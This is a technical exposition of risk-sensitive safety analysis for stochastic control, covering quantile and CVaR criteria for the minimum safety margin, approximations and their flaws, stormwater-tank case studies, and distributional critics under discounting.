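A quantile of M needs no running minimum. Some policy achieves a quantile of at least z at level α exactly when the smallest possible P(M < z) is no more than α. For a given z, a run falls below the threshold if it ever enters a state with ℓ(x) < z. The engineer can therefore treat those states as the failure set and minimise the probability of entering it:

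p_N(x) = 1 if ℓ(x) < z, and 0 otherwise

pₖ(x) = 1 if ℓ(x) < z, and otherwise the min over u of E[ pₖ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) ]

This is the older probabilistic reachability calculation with the boundary moved from 0 to z, and it uses the original state. Once a run's margin crosses z, the result for that run is settled, however far below z the margin falls.

The smallest probability never falls as z rises, because a run that stays above a high threshold also stays above a low one. The engineer can therefore find the best quantile by repeatedly halving the range of thresholds. If the possible margins span 2 feet, eight solves find it to within 0.01 feet. Solving for a grid of thresholds gives the best quantile at every α.

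In the example, the gamble sends 1% of runs below 0 and the sure loss sends 10%, so at α = 5% the gamble gives the best quantile, 0. For α below 1%, the sure loss is better, with a quantile of −2 against −10. At α = 10%, both actions have a quantile of 5 because the allowance covers every run that reaches B, so the criterion ranks them equally. A policy that optimises a quantile also need not limit the damage once a run has crossed z. In the pond, with z = 0, it could leave a gate shut after the first inch of overflow. A second rule, such as minimising the expected depth, would have to apply from then on.

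CVaR combines many thresholds. The expected shortfall below s is the area under the probability curve up to s:

E[(s − M)₊] = the integral of P(M < z) over all z below s

For example, a run with M = −3 and s = 0 lies below every threshold between −3 and 0, and the length of that interval, 3, is its shortfall. Each probability in the integral is easy to minimise separately, but the best policy may differ between thresholds, and the controller can follow only one.

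For thresholds between −10 and −2, the sure loss is best, because no run falls below them. For thresholds between −2 and 0, the gamble is best, because 1% of runs fall below them instead of 10%. With s = 0, the sure loss has a total area of 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 and the gamble has 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. Taking the better action at every threshold separately would give 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and hence a CVaR of −0.2 at α = 10%. No policy achieves that, since the best achievable CVaR is −1. Separate minimisation gives an optimistic value, so it can rule a state out of the safe set if that value is below −r, but it can't show that a state belongs.

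A single policy can weigh the thresholds correctly by using the running minimum, which shows which thresholds the run has already crossed. Those crossings are permanent, so the controller need only consider thresholds below both s and the running minimum. In the damaged run at B, this excludes the thresholds between −5 and 0, which include the only ones at which the gamble was the better choice.

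### Comparison with accumulated rewards

Most research on tail risk in sequential decisions concerns the sum of rewards along a run. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the standard exact method for optimising the CVaR of this sum, which Bäuerle and Ott proposed in 2011. This method also fixes the threshold in the optimisation formula and enlarges the state, but the variable it adds is the total reward so far. In the enlarged problem, the reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is minus the amount by which the total falls below the threshold.

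A running minimum needs a smaller grid than a running total. The minimum stays within the range of possible margins however long the run is, whereas the total's range can grow with the number of steps. If each step has a value between 0 and 2, the minimum over 20 steps also lies between 0 and 2, but the undiscounted total lies between 0 and 40, so a grid of the same fineness needs twenty times as many points for the total.

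The minimum is harder to work with mathematically, though. Chapman and colleagues point out that sums and integrals of non-negative functions can be interchanged but maxima and integrals generally cannot, so they had to develop new proofs instead of reusing those for accumulated costs.

Learning by trial and error is slow when the only penalty comes at the end, because the learner gets no feedback on its actions until the run is over. Luo and Delage describe a remedy by Mead and colleagues, who cap the total reward at the threshold and use the change in the capped total as the reward at each step. The same method works for margins. If the record starts at s and the penalty at each step is the amount by which the record drops, the penalties add up to exactly (s − M)₊. The problem then has ordinary step-by-step penalties on the enlarged state.

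*Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) presents dynamic programs for quantiles of a total reward, with the risk level as an extra state variable. In an earlier version by Li and colleagues (2022), the planner divides α, the allowed fraction of bad runs, among the possible next states. If next state x′ has probability P(x′) and receives the level α(x′), the sum of P(x′) α(x′) must not exceed α. The planner picks the division that maximises the lowest resulting quantile. The same rule applies to the minimum margin, except that the planner takes the smaller of ℓ(x) and the later quantile instead of adding a reward.

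In the A/B example with α = 5%, state A needs no allowance because its margin is certain, so B can have a level of 50% (0.1 × 50% = 5%). At that level, the gamble's quantile is 0 and the sure loss's is −2, so the planner gambles, which matches the threshold calculation. With α = 0.5%, B's level is 5% and the gamble's quantile is −10, so the planner takes the sure loss.

Dividing the allowance requires known transition probabilities and a constrained optimisation at every update. Hau and colleagues use a simpler rule, which draws a level for the next state x′ uniformly between 0 and 1, looks up the best quantile at that state and level, and takes the α-quantile of the result over both the next state and the random level. A learner can apply this rule using observed transitions. The rule is correct for the same reason as the threshold method. The fraction of levels at which the best quantile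 at x′ lies below z equals the smallest probability of falling below z from x′, and only one threshold ultimately matters.

The same shortcut doesn't work for CVaR. In the example, averaging the best quantiles up to α = 10% again gives −0.2, which no single policy can attain because each quantile may belong to a different policy. Luo and Delage point out more generally that static CVaR does not split into a CVaR problem at each step, whereas a static quantile has a nested form. They add the average of the tail quantiles to the CVaR objective so that a learning algorithm can use all its runs instead of only the worst ones.

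Hau and colleagues' policy has to update its level after every transition. It subtracts the reward just received from its target quantile, adjusts for the discount, and finds the lowest level at which the next state can still achieve the remainder. The action therefore depends on the history, and they note that every optimal policy may depend on it. The minimum margin requires no such updates because the target z stays the same throughout the run, and a policy that depends only on the step and the current state is optimal for that threshold.

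### The two-tank stormwater study

Chapman and colleagues tested the exact CVaR method on a model of a two-tank urban stormwater system. Runoff enters both tanks, and water flows between them by gravity through a valve that the controller can open and close. Tank 2 also drains into a storm sewer, which is harmless. If the water rises above 3 feet in tank 1 or 4 feet in tank 2, the excess goes into a combined sewer, which also carries untreated wastewater and can overflow into a nearby lake or river. The cost is the larger of the two excess heights, or zero if neither tank is too full, so the margin is clipped.

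A run lasts one hour, in 20 steps of three minutes. The state grid covers levels from 0 to 5 feet in tank 1 and 0 to 6 feet in tank 2, and the running maximum of the cost ranges from 0 to 2 feet. If the water would rise above the grid, the model holds it at the top, so any excess over 2 feet counts as 2 feet. The runoff has a mean of 12.2 cubic feet per second, a variance of 9.9 and a positive skew, based on a simulated design storm, an artificial storm that local governments use when setting drainage rules.

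The baseline uses the valve. Three alternatives each change one thing:

- a pump that can move up to 10 cubic feet per second in either direction replaces the valve;
- tank 1 gains its own outlet to the storm sewer;
- tank 2 has 20% more surface area.

Chapman and colleagues computed the safe sets at five risk levels, from 0.99 down to 0.00005, and for tolerated average excesses r between 0.1 and 1.9 feet. They compared the results with their earlier approximation, which keeps the original two-dimensional state and replaces the maximum with a smooth function whose sharpness λ the engineer must tune. They tried values of λ from 10 to 120 and chose 20 because it gave relatively large safe sets at the more cautious risk levels.

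The table gives the increase in the number of safe starting states over the baseline, for r = 1 foot. Each cell lists the exact method's result first and the approximation's second.

| Risk level α | Pump | Outlet on tank 1 | Larger tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 93% / 260% | 7.9% / 6.9% | 34% / 93% |
| 0.05 | 210% / 360% | 6.8% / 5.9% | 71% / 130% |
| 0.005 | 310% / 510% | 5.9% / 7.2% | 110% / 190% |
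| 0.0005 | 490% / 760% | 5.5% / 3.0% | 180% / 280% |
| 0.00005 | 900% / 1,400% | 5.4% / 3.1% | 330% / 530% |

The pump helps most at every level and the extra outlet least. The tank sizes probably explain much of this. If nothing drained, an hour of average runoff would raise tank 2 by about 4.4 feet, more than its limit, but tank 1 by only about 1.5 feet. A pump can lift water out of tank 2 even when tank 1 is fuller, which a valve cannot do. The outlet on tank 1 enlarges the safe set only along that tank's axis, and when tank 2 starts high, the set matches the baseline's. With the pump, the safe sets are closer to rectangles, so the permissible level in one tank depends less on the level in the other.

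The percentages for the pump and the larger tank grow as α falls partly because the baseline set shrinks. A 900% increase over a small set can add fewer states than a 93% increase over a large one. Comparing designs within a row is therefore more reliable than comparing percentages down a column.

Chapman and colleagues conclude that the approximation tends to overstate the effect of a design change. For the pump and the larger tank, it overstates the effect by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.8, but for the outlet it gives a smaller effect than the exact method at four of the five levels. It still ranks the three changes in the same order every time, which supports their suggestion to screen many designs with the approximation, then study a few with the exact method.

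The exact method took about 54 hours on 30 processor cores for all four designs, or 13.5 hours per design. The approximation took about 10 minutes per design on a laptop with two to four cores, for one value of λ. The exact method therefore used roughly 600 to 1,200 times as many core-hours, though trying a dozen values of λ on every design would reduce the ratio to between 50 and 100. Chapman and colleagues describe the timings as a rough comparison of naive programs. The timings include a separate dynamic program for every s, which the single recursion above would avoid.

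The results for the smallest risk levels depend heavily on the storm model. At α = 0.00005 the average covers the worst one in 20,000 runs, and the study assumes that the runoff in each three-minute step is independent of the runoff in other steps. High and low steps therefore largely cancel, so the standard deviation of the runoff falls from 26% of the mean for a single step to about 6% for the whole hour. Heavy rain usually lasts longer than three minutes, and if the runoff stayed at one random level throughout the run, the hourly figure would also be 26%. The true tail could therefore be much worse than the computed one. The exact method can handle persistent rain if the state includes the storm's current intensity, but this adds a fourth dimension to a grid that already covers two water levels and the running minimum.

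## Which approximations avoid the enlarged state, and how cautious are they?

Tracking the running minimum adds a dimension to the grid, which can make the exact CVaR solution slow to compute. Chapman and colleagues had already developed two methods that need less computation. Their 2019 method instead adds the risk level, which lies between 0 and 1, to the state. Their 2021 method uses only the original state. They designed both to be cautious, so that any state that either method classifies as safe belongs to the true safe set.

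Costs are easier to work with here than margins, so let g(x) = −ℓ(x) be the depth past the boundary, which is negative on the safe side. Let G = −M be the largest value of g over a run. The CVaR of G is the average of its highest values, and a state belongs to the risk-sensitive safe set if some policy keeps that average at or below r.

### A sum of exponentials in place of the maximum

Both methods replace the maximum with a log-sum-exp. For any λ > 0,

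max of g(xₖ) ≤ (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ g(xₖ)) ≤ max of g(xₖ) + log(N + 1)/λ

The sum has N + 1 terms, so it is at least as large as its largest term and at most N + 1 times as large. In the pond run with levels of 2, 4, 4.5 and 3 feet, the largest g is −0.5. The middle expression is −0.499 with λ = 10, but +0.15 with λ = 1, which would count as an overflow even though the water stayed at least half a foot below the rim.

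In the 2019 conference paper, Chapman and colleagues compute the smallest CVaR that any policy can achieve for the sum Σ exp(λ g(xₖ)), and accept a state if the result is at most exp(λr). They prove that every accepted state belongs to the true safe set. Replacing the maximum with a sum let them use the value iteration that Chow and colleagues published in 2015 for the CVaR of a total cost.

### Carrying the risk level along

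This value iteration uses the adversary who reweights runs. Let y be the current risk level, which starts at α. Beginning with J_N(x, y) = exp(λ g(x)), the recursion is

Jₖ(x, y) = exp(λ g(x)) + min over u of max over R of E[ R(w) Jₖ₊₁(x′, y R(w)) ]

The adversary multiplies the probability of each disturbance w by R(w), which lies between 0 and 1/y and averages 1. The next state x′ gets the level y R(w), so a state that the adversary has made ten times as likely gets a level ten times as high. In the A/B example with α = 10%, B gets the correct level, 100%.

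This calculation is exact for a fixed policy that ignores y. But the recursion also chooses an action at every state and level, and Chapman and colleagues could not prove that the result is still the best achievable CVaR. They had not shown that the adversary's worst multipliers against the finished policy are the same ones that set the levels on which the policy acts. Based on Chow and colleagues' paper, they conjectured that they are.

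### Why the pond test could not expose an error

Chapman and colleagues tested the method on the stormwater pond over a four-hour horizon of 48 steps, with λ = 10. The grid had 66 water levels and 9 risk levels, and the computation took about 3 hours 6 minutes on a laptop. For comparison, they simulated 100,000 runs from each grid point. Even when the pond started empty, the tail-average overflow was at least 0.25 feet for most risk levels, so they judged the pond too small.

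The value iteration and simulation estimates of the CVaR of the sum were similar except at small risk levels. The average difference was 1.4 times the simulated value and the largest was 18.7 times. Because the sum is on an exponential scale, these large ratios correspond to much smaller differences in water level. At the worst point, the value iteration's estimate was 19.7 times the simulated one, a difference of log(19.7)/10, or about 0.3 feet of water.

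Interpolation probably caused part of the difference. With λ = 10 and grid levels 0.1 feet apart, the exponential cost grows by a factor of about 2.7 from one level to the next, and linear interpolation between them overstates it by up to 13%. These errors can compound over 48 steps. Simulation is also least reliable at small α, where few runs fall in the tail.

Chapman and colleagues took the agreement as support for their conjecture, but the test had little chance of disproving it. The doubtful step matters only if the best action depends on the risk level, and in this model it never does. Even the lightest runoff exceeds what the outlet can drain, so the water never falls and the best policy is always to keep the valve open. Because they knew this policy in advance, they could estimate the true optimum by simulation.

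### The counterexample

*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) showed that the value iteration can give the wrong answer however fine the grid. In its example, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, the controller can take a reward of 0 for certain, or gamble on −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, the reward is always 10.

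At α = 50%, taking the certain 0 gives a CVaR of 0, because the worst half of runs are those from the first state. With the gamble, the worst half is the 20% of runs that end at −50 plus 30% that end at 10, which average −14. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the value iteration returns 4.

It does so because the recursion lets the controller respond to the adversary. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, the level there is 100% and the controller takes the gamble, which has a mean of 40. If the adversary puts a weight of 0.4 on it, the level is 40%, the gamble is worth −50, and the controller takes the certain 0. The adversary's best choice is a weight of 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the second state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. A real controller has to choose its action before the adversary chooses the weights. If it chooses the certain 0, the adversary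 puts all the weight on the first state and the value is 0. Because the two actions tie at the 60% level, an unlucky tie-break would select the gamble, whose true value is −14 although the recursion reports 4.

Hau and colleagues list the 2019 reachability paper among those whose claims or hypotheses of optimality their result refutes. Their example uses rewards, whereas the conjecture concerns sums of exponentials, but subtracting each reward from 101 gives costs of 151, 1, 101 and 91. These are all positive, so each equals exp(λg) for some g. Ten equally likely disturbances can produce both the random start and the gamble. The best achievable CVaR of the final cost is 101, but value iteration gives 97. Earlier states add the same constant to both values, so the conjecture is false in general.

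Letting the controller respond to the adversary can only lower the computed cost, so the error is always optimistic and the accepted set can be too large. Replacing the maximum with a sum errs on the cautious side, which may offset this error in a particular case but isn't guaranteed to. The proof that accepted states are safe applies to the true minimum CVaR of the sum, which the algorithm doesn't always compute.

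In a preprint submitted in September 2019, Chapman and colleagues claimed to prove the value iteration correct for a class of linear systems. They did not repeat the claim in the 2021 journal paper, where they described the derivation of the algorithm as an open question and said that nobody knew whether its output was an upper or a lower bound. Hau and colleagues' argument shows that, for costs, its output is a lower bound.

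### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the error to the risk levels. They analyse a version of the counterexample with three actions in the first state. At α = 50%, the value iteration's policy takes action 2 there if the level is at most 50%, and action 1 if it is higher. The computed multipliers leave the level at 50%, so the controller takes action 2. The worst half of runs are then exactly those that pass through this state. The true adversary doubles their weight, which would raise the level to 100%. The policy takes action 1 at that level, so no assignment of levels is consistent with both the policy and its own worst case.

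They prove that the computed value of any policy that uses the risk level is at least its true CVaR of reward. The two are equal when such a consistent assignment exists, as it always does for a policy that ignores the level. An engineer can therefore still use the value iteration to propose a policy, as long as the CVaR comes from a separate calculation or simulation of that policy.

The method was also meant to provide a single policy for every starting α, but Godbout and Durand show that this can be impossible. In their example, the best policies for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest. The running-minimum method doesn't have this problem because its plans depend on a threshold s instead of a risk level.

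### A bound that needs only an ordinary average

The 2021 method gives up exact treatment of the tail. Write Y for the sum Σ exp(λ g(xₖ)). For any policy, Chapman and colleagues prove that

CVaR of G ≤ (1/λ) log( E[Y] / α )

The proof takes three steps:

CVaR of G ≤ (1/λ) CVaR of log Y ≤ (1/λ) log(CVaR of Y) ≤ (1/λ) log(E[Y]/α)

The first inequality is the log-sum-exp upper bound. It is nearly exact when one step of the run is much worse than the rest, and loosest when all steps are equally bad. The error is at most log(N + 1)/λ.

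The second step moves the logarithm outside the CVaR. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the mean for each reweighting of the runs, so the same holds for the worst reweighting. This step is exact if all the runs in the tail are equally bad. If they differ, the exponential gives most of the weight to the worst of them, and more so as λ grows.

The third follows from the optimisation formula for CVaR with the trial threshold set to zero. Because Y is positive, the part of its mean that comes from the worst fraction α of runs can't exceed the whole mean. The step is loose when ordinary runs contribute much of E[Y]. If the tail contributes m times as much as all the other runs, this step adds log(1 + 1/m)/λ to the bound. Chapman and colleagues compute m at α = 5% for two log-normal distributions of Y. It is about 0.35 for the standard one and about 1.7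 for one with σ = 2, so the bound is tighter for the heavier tail.

In the two-outcome example, G is −1 in 99% of runs and 10 in 1%, so its true CVaR at α = 5% is 1.2. If each run has a single state, the first inequality is exact. Of the other two steps, one raises λ and the other lowers it.

| λ | (1/λ) log(CVaR of Y) | Full bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 29.2 |
| 0.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
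| 5 | 9.7 | 9.7 |

At small λ the third inequality does most of the damage, and at large λ the second does. As λ grows without limit, the bound approaches the worst case, 10. The statement in the 2019 paper that a larger λ can narrow the gap to the true safe set is therefore right only up to a point. (The 2021 theorem assumes λ ≥ 1, but the three inequalities hold for any positive λ.)

### One solution for every α, and one policy

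Since Y is a sum and the bound uses only its mean, finding the policy that minimises E[Y] is an ordinary dynamic program on the original state:

V_N(x) = exp(λ g(x))

Vₖ(x) = exp(λ g(x)) + min over u of E[ Vₖ₊₁( f(x, u, w) ) ]

The recursion does not depend on α or r. A state x is certified at (α, r) if V₀(x) ≤ α exp(λr), so one table of V₀ gives the certified set for every α and r.

The policy is therefore also the same for every α, and how cautious it is depends only on λ. In the A/B example, if only the lowest safety margin in each run counts, the policy takes the sure loss at B for any λ above about 0.15. It does so even at α = 10%, where the gamble has the better CVaR.

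Each value of λ gives a valid certificate, so an engineer can solve the program for several values and accept a state that passes under any of them. The controller then uses the policy for the λ that certified its starting state.

### The entropic value-at-risk and Markov's inequality

Tuning λ can improve the bound only down to a known risk measure, the entropic value-at-risk. In the definition that Hau and colleagues give, converted to costs, it is

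EVaR of G at α = min over λ > 0 of (1/λ) log( E[exp(λG)] / α )

Y lies between exp(λG) and (N + 1) exp(λG). The 2021 bound is therefore at least the EVaR, which is always at least the CVaR, and it exceeds the EVaR by at most log(N + 1)/λ plus any extra gap from a poor choice of λ.

EVaR also has an adversary, who may choose any distribution whose relative entropy from the original is at most log(1/α). There is no cap on how much more likely a single run can become. In the two-outcome example at α = 5%, the EVaR adversary can raise the failure probability to about 77% and the CVaR adversary can raise it to 20%, so EVaR is about 7.45 and CVaR is 1.2. The bound can therefore be extremely cautious for rare, deep failures, even with the best λ.

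The extra caution does buy a stronger guarantee. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random variable with mean E[Y] reaches a level c with probability at most E[Y]/c. Applied to the condition E[Y] ≤ α exp(λr), this gives, for any depth d of at least r,

P(G ≥ d) ≤ α exp(−λ(d − r))

With λ = 22, α = 5% and r = 1 foot, at most 5% of runs go 1 foot past the limit and at most 0.55% go 1.1 feet past it. For a clipped margin, the CVaR condition alone would allow up to 4.5% of runs to reach 1.1 feet.

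### The thermostat and the two tanks

Chapman and colleagues first tried the bound on the heating example, where the temperature should stay between 20 and 21 °C for an hour, divided into 12 steps. The random disturbance ranged from −0.5 to +0.5 °C and was skewed left, skewed right, or not skewed. For each λ from 3 to 20, they computed the policy, simulated 100,000 runs from each starting temperature, and estimated the CVaR of G at five risk levels from 0.99 to 0.001.

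The computed bound lay above the simulated CVaR in the plotted cases, as the theorem requires. No single λ was best for all starting temperatures, risk levels and noise shapes. The paper presents its safe sets with λ = 14 because that value worked well at small α. With 13 states in a run, the first inequality alone can add log(13)/14, or about 0.18 °C, to the bound, which is more than a third of the distance from the middle of the band to its edge.

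The second test used two connected stormwater tanks, with limits of 3.5 and 5 feet, over two hours in 24 steps. It used λ = 22, chosen by trying increasing whole numbers until the certified sets stopped visibly improving. A run has 25 states, so the first inequality can be loose by up to log(25)/22, or about 0.15 feet.

Here the bound is loose even for the safest runs. The margin is clipped, so g is 0 at every safe step and each such step adds 1 to Y. A run that never overflows has Y = 25, so the bound can never fall below log(25/α)/22, which is 0.28 feet at α = 5% and 0.46 feet at α = 0.1%. If r is below that figure, the method certifies no state, even one from which overflow is impossible.

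The table gives the certified states as a percentage of the states from which the same policy met the CVaR requirement in simulation.

| Tolerated depth r | α = 0.99 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.005 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 feet | 74.3% | 77.3% | 76.6% | 76.0% | 72.5% |
| 1 foot | 82.9% | 84.2% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.5 feet | 84.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% | 69.9% | 66.0% |

Chapman and colleagues also found that the certified and simulated sets had similar outlines. They suggest that engineers can use the certified set to see how much a high starting level in one tank restricts the safe level in the other.

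These percentages measure how cautious the bound is for only one policy, which minimises E[Y]. The risk-sensitive safe set allows any policy, including those that minimise the CVaR, so it contains at least as many states and may contain many more. The bound can therefore certify a smaller share of that set than the table shows.

The bottom row is probably a special case. The model's state space ends at 5 feet in the first tank and 6.5 feet in the second, each exactly 1.5 feet above that tank's limit. If the simulation capped the water at those levels, as the 2019 pond test did, no run could exceed a limit by more than 1.5 feet, and every starting state would meet the requirement under any policy. The row would then give the certified share of the whole grid. This would also explain why the share falls steadily with α, since only the certified set would be shrinking.

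### Spreading the adversary's budget evenly

The 2021 paper also proposes a risk measure that needs neither λ nor an extra state variable. Its adversary may multiply the transition probabilities at each of N steps by at most α^(−1/N), so the product over a run is at most 1/α, the same limit as for CVaR. Each multiplier can depend on the time, the current state, the control and the next state, but not on the earlier history.

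Chapman and colleagues bound the best value of this measure for a total cost, using a dynamic program on the original state. At each step, the program adds the current cost to the worst reweighted average of the next value and picks the control that minimises the result. The proof requires bounded costs with a mild continuity property, and transition probabilities that vary continuously with the state and control. It applies to sums of costs, not to the maximum cost G. Chapman and colleagues did not test the method numerically.

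For any bounded cost, the new measure provably lies between the mean and the CVaR. An upper bound on it therefore limits the mean but not the CVaR, and a state can pass the new test yet fail the CVaR test by a wide margin. Suppose the two outcomes in the earlier example depend on a single disturbance in a run of 24 steps. At α = 5%, the per-step limit is 20^(1/24), or about 1.13, so the adversary can raise the failure probability only from 1% to 1.13%. The reweighted mean margin is then 0.875, barely below the true mean of 0.89, while the CVaR is −1.2. With more steps, the per-step limit moves closer to 1, so a failure that depends on a single disturbance affects the new measure almost no more than it affects the mean.

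## How does a critic learn the whole distribution of the minimum margin?

The exact CVaR method and its approximations all need the probabilities of the disturbances, whereas a quantile critic learns from recorded transitions. For each state, it estimates several quantiles of M, and the average of the lowest ones is an estimate of the CVaR.

We first assume that the policy is fixed and uses only the present state, so the critic only has to predict. This is much easier than also choosing the actions. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that, even for ordinary rewards, the recursion for a whole distribution stops being a contraction once the controller picks the best action at every step.

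### The error of averaging too early

Suppose the margin at x is 0.2, and the lowest margin after x is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The minimum margin from x is 0.2 in half the runs and −1 in the other half, so its mean is −0.4. A scalar critic that follows Rao and colleagues' equation averages over the next states before taking the minimum, so it gets 0 for the future and outputs min{0.2, 0} = 0.

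The estimate is too high because the average counts the good outcome as +1, although the present margin limits it to 0.2. The scalar recursion never underestimates the mean, since the minimum of ℓ and an average is never below the average of the minima. The error can also change the verdict by making a negative mean look positive. If +1 has a probability of 60%, the scalar recursion gives min{0.2, 0.2} = 0.2, while the true mean is −0.28 and 40% of runs fail.

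Most safety critics use a sampled update that takes the minimum separately for each observed next state. This avoids the error if the next state already determines the outcome. But suppose the system first moves to a state x′ with a margin of 1, and chance then decides between +1 and −1. The critic correctly learns a mean of 0 at x′, but the update at x again gives min{0.2, 0} = 0. More data doesn't help, because the mean at x′ is 0 whether the outcomes are ±1 or always 0.

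*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has the same kind of problem with a maximum instead of a minimum. It defines the value of an action as the expected largest discounted reward along a run, and its recursion takes the larger of the present reward and a discounted later value. That later value is already an expectation, so under random dynamics the result can be too low.

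### The recursion in distribution

The gap disappears if the critic keeps the distribution and leaves the averaging to the end. Write =ᵈ when two random variables have the same distribution. Then

M(x) =ᵈ min{ ℓ(x), M(x′) }

We can sample M(x) by drawing a next state x′, drawing a minimum margin from the distribution at x′, and taking the smaller of that margin and ℓ(x). In the example, this gives 0.2 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of which step decides the outcome.

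Taking the minimum with ℓ never reverses the order of two runs, so any quantile of min{ℓ, M}, such as the 5% quantile, is the minimum of ℓ and the same quantile of M.

Mixing over next states is harder. Suppose that x leads with equal probability to a state C, where M is always +1, or to a state D, where M is −1 in a fraction q of runs and +1 otherwise. If q is 8%, the 5% quantiles at C and D are +1 and −1, and their average is 0. But M is −1 in only 4% of runs from x, so the true 5% quantile at x is +1. If q is 20%, the quantiles at C and D are unchanged, but M is −1 in 10% of runs from x, so the true quantile is −1. A critic that stored only the 5% quantile at each state could not distinguish the two cases, so it has to learn other levels as well, even if the engineer wants only one.

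Thresholds mix more simply than quantiles. For any margin z, under the fixed policy,

P(M(x) < z) = 1 if ℓ(x) < z, and otherwise E[ P(M(x′) < z) ]

This is the same probability calculation that finds the best quantile, except that no action is chosen. The distributional recursion therefore solves a failure-probability equation for every z at once. At z = 0, the solution is the ordinary probability of failure.

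The critic can predict the distribution without the running minimum as an extra state variable. If the margin has already fallen to m, the minimum over the whole run is min{m, M(x)}, so the engineer can cap each predicted quantile at m and average the capped quantiles to get the CVaR. Capping the CVaR itself would bring back the averaging error.

### Why the recursion has too many solutions

For a run of fixed length, the recursion starts from the last step and has one solution. But most critics don't take the number of remaining steps as an input, so the same unknown function appears on both sides of the equation, which then has many solutions. If M solves the recursion, so does min{c, M} for any constant c, because capping at c and capping at ℓ(x) can happen in either order. If c is below every possible margin, min{c, M} is just the constant c, a wrong answer that also solves the undiscounted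 scalar equation.

The true distribution is the highest of these solutions. Unrolling the recursion for many steps shows that no solution can exceed the smallest margin along the trajectory. A critic that starts too high will therefore come down, but the updates may not raise one that starts too low.

*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* studies a yes-or-no version of the problem with deterministic dynamics, where one false solution labels every state and action unsafe. In its experiments, adding known safe states to the training data helped keep the network from collapsing to that solution.

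Fontanari and colleagues fix the boundary values of their reach-avoid probabilities. Under a standard assumption, these values leave only one solution, so the method can learn without a discount. Boundary values help less in a pure safety task, because it has no target and a run that stays safe forever never reaches a boundary.

### Two ways to discount a distribution

The usual remedy is the discount γ, but for a distribution the scalar equation no longer settles what discounting means. One possibility is to shrink every sample towards the present margin:

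Z(x) =ᵈ (1 − γ) ℓ(x) + γ min{ ℓ(x), Z(x′) }

Another is to end the run at random:

Z(x) =ᵈ ℓ(x) with probability 1 − γ, and min{ ℓ(x), Z(x′) } with probability γ

Given the same distribution at x′, the shrinking and stopping versions have the same mean after one step. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that a run continues, which is literally its role in the stopping version. Code that applies the scalar formula to each quantile computes the shrinking version.

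The stopping version keeps the meaning of the thresholds. Its probability of falling below z obeys the equation above with γ in front of the expectation, so a run that first falls below z after k steps counts with weight γᵏ. Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL) learns this discounted risk at z = 0. Fontanari and colleagues point out that such a critic gives more weight to near-term failures and doesn't give the probability of ever failing. The shrinking version has no such interpretation, because its samples blend margins from different times.

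Both versions are optimistic, because ending a run early can only miss low margins, and blending a low margin with a higher present one can only raise it. So if an exactly computed discounted quantile is negative, the true quantile is negative too, but a positive one doesn't guarantee that the true quantile is positive.

### A certain failure k steps ahead

Consider a system that always fails after exactly k steps, with a margin of 1 before the failure and −1 at the failure. The true M is −1 in every run. The shrinking version gives 1 − 2γᵏ in every run. The stopping version gives −1 with probability γᵏ and 1 otherwise. The table uses γ = 0.9.

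| Steps to failure k | Shrinking: every quantile | Stopping: probability of −1 | Stopping: 5% quantile | Stopping: 5% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.80 | 90% | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | −0.06 | 53% | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.04 | 48% | −1 | −1 |
| 28 | +0.90 | 5.2% | −1 | −1 |
| 29 | +0.91 | 4.7% | +1 | −0.88 |
| 36 | +0.95 | 2.3% | +1 | +0.10 |

Seven or more steps before the failure, the shrinking version makes every quantile positive. Lowering α from 5% to 0.1% changes nothing, because the distribution has no spread. In the stopping version, the failure shows up in the 5% quantile up to 28 steps ahead and in the 5% CVaR up to 35 steps ahead. Each halving of α extends the quantile's range by only six to seven steps. With γ = 0.99, the ranges are 68 steps for the shrinking version and 298 for the stopping version's 5% quantile.

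The shrinking version can detect a failure earlier than the stopping version. If the margin is b before the failure and −d at it, the shrinking version is negative as long as γᵏ exceeds b/(b + d), so deeper failures show up earlier. The 5% quantile of the stopping version is negative only when γᵏ exceeds 5%, however deep the failure is. The shrinking version therefore detects the failure earlier when d is more than 19 times b.

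A cautious α guards against unlucky runs, but it doesn't remove the bias from discounting, which gives little weight to late failures even when they happen in every run. Engineers can raise γ, give the critic the number of remaining steps as an input, or change the equation. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) changes the equation for a scalar value, using a discounted operator whose only fixed point keeps the boundary between positive and negative values in the correct place. A comparable operator for a whole distribution would remove the conflict between discounting and accuracy, but it would also have to work with the quantiles that the critic stores.

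### Which version works with quantiles

Whether a distributional recursion is a contraction depends on how one measures the distance between two distributions. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) makes this point for summed rewards, where the contraction factor is γ raised to a power that depends on the metric. For margins, the two most important distances are W₁ and W∞. Both compare the distributions at each quantile level, such as the 5% quantile of one with the 5% quantile of the other. W₁ is the average gap over all levels, and W∞ is the largest gap.

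The shrinking version multiplies every difference between two later samples by at most γ. Mixing over next states can't increase the largest difference, so the recursion contracts by γ in W∞. It also contracts by γ in W₁.

In the stopping version, a fraction 1 − γ of runs end at ℓ(x) under both guesses and no longer differ, while the remaining runs may differ as much as before. The average gap therefore shrinks by a factor of γ, but the largest gap need not shrink. Distances that average the p-th power of the gap, with 1 < p < ∞, lie between these two cases and shrink by a factor of γ^(1/p). The difference between the two guesses' probabilities of falling below each threshold also shrinks by a factor of γ.

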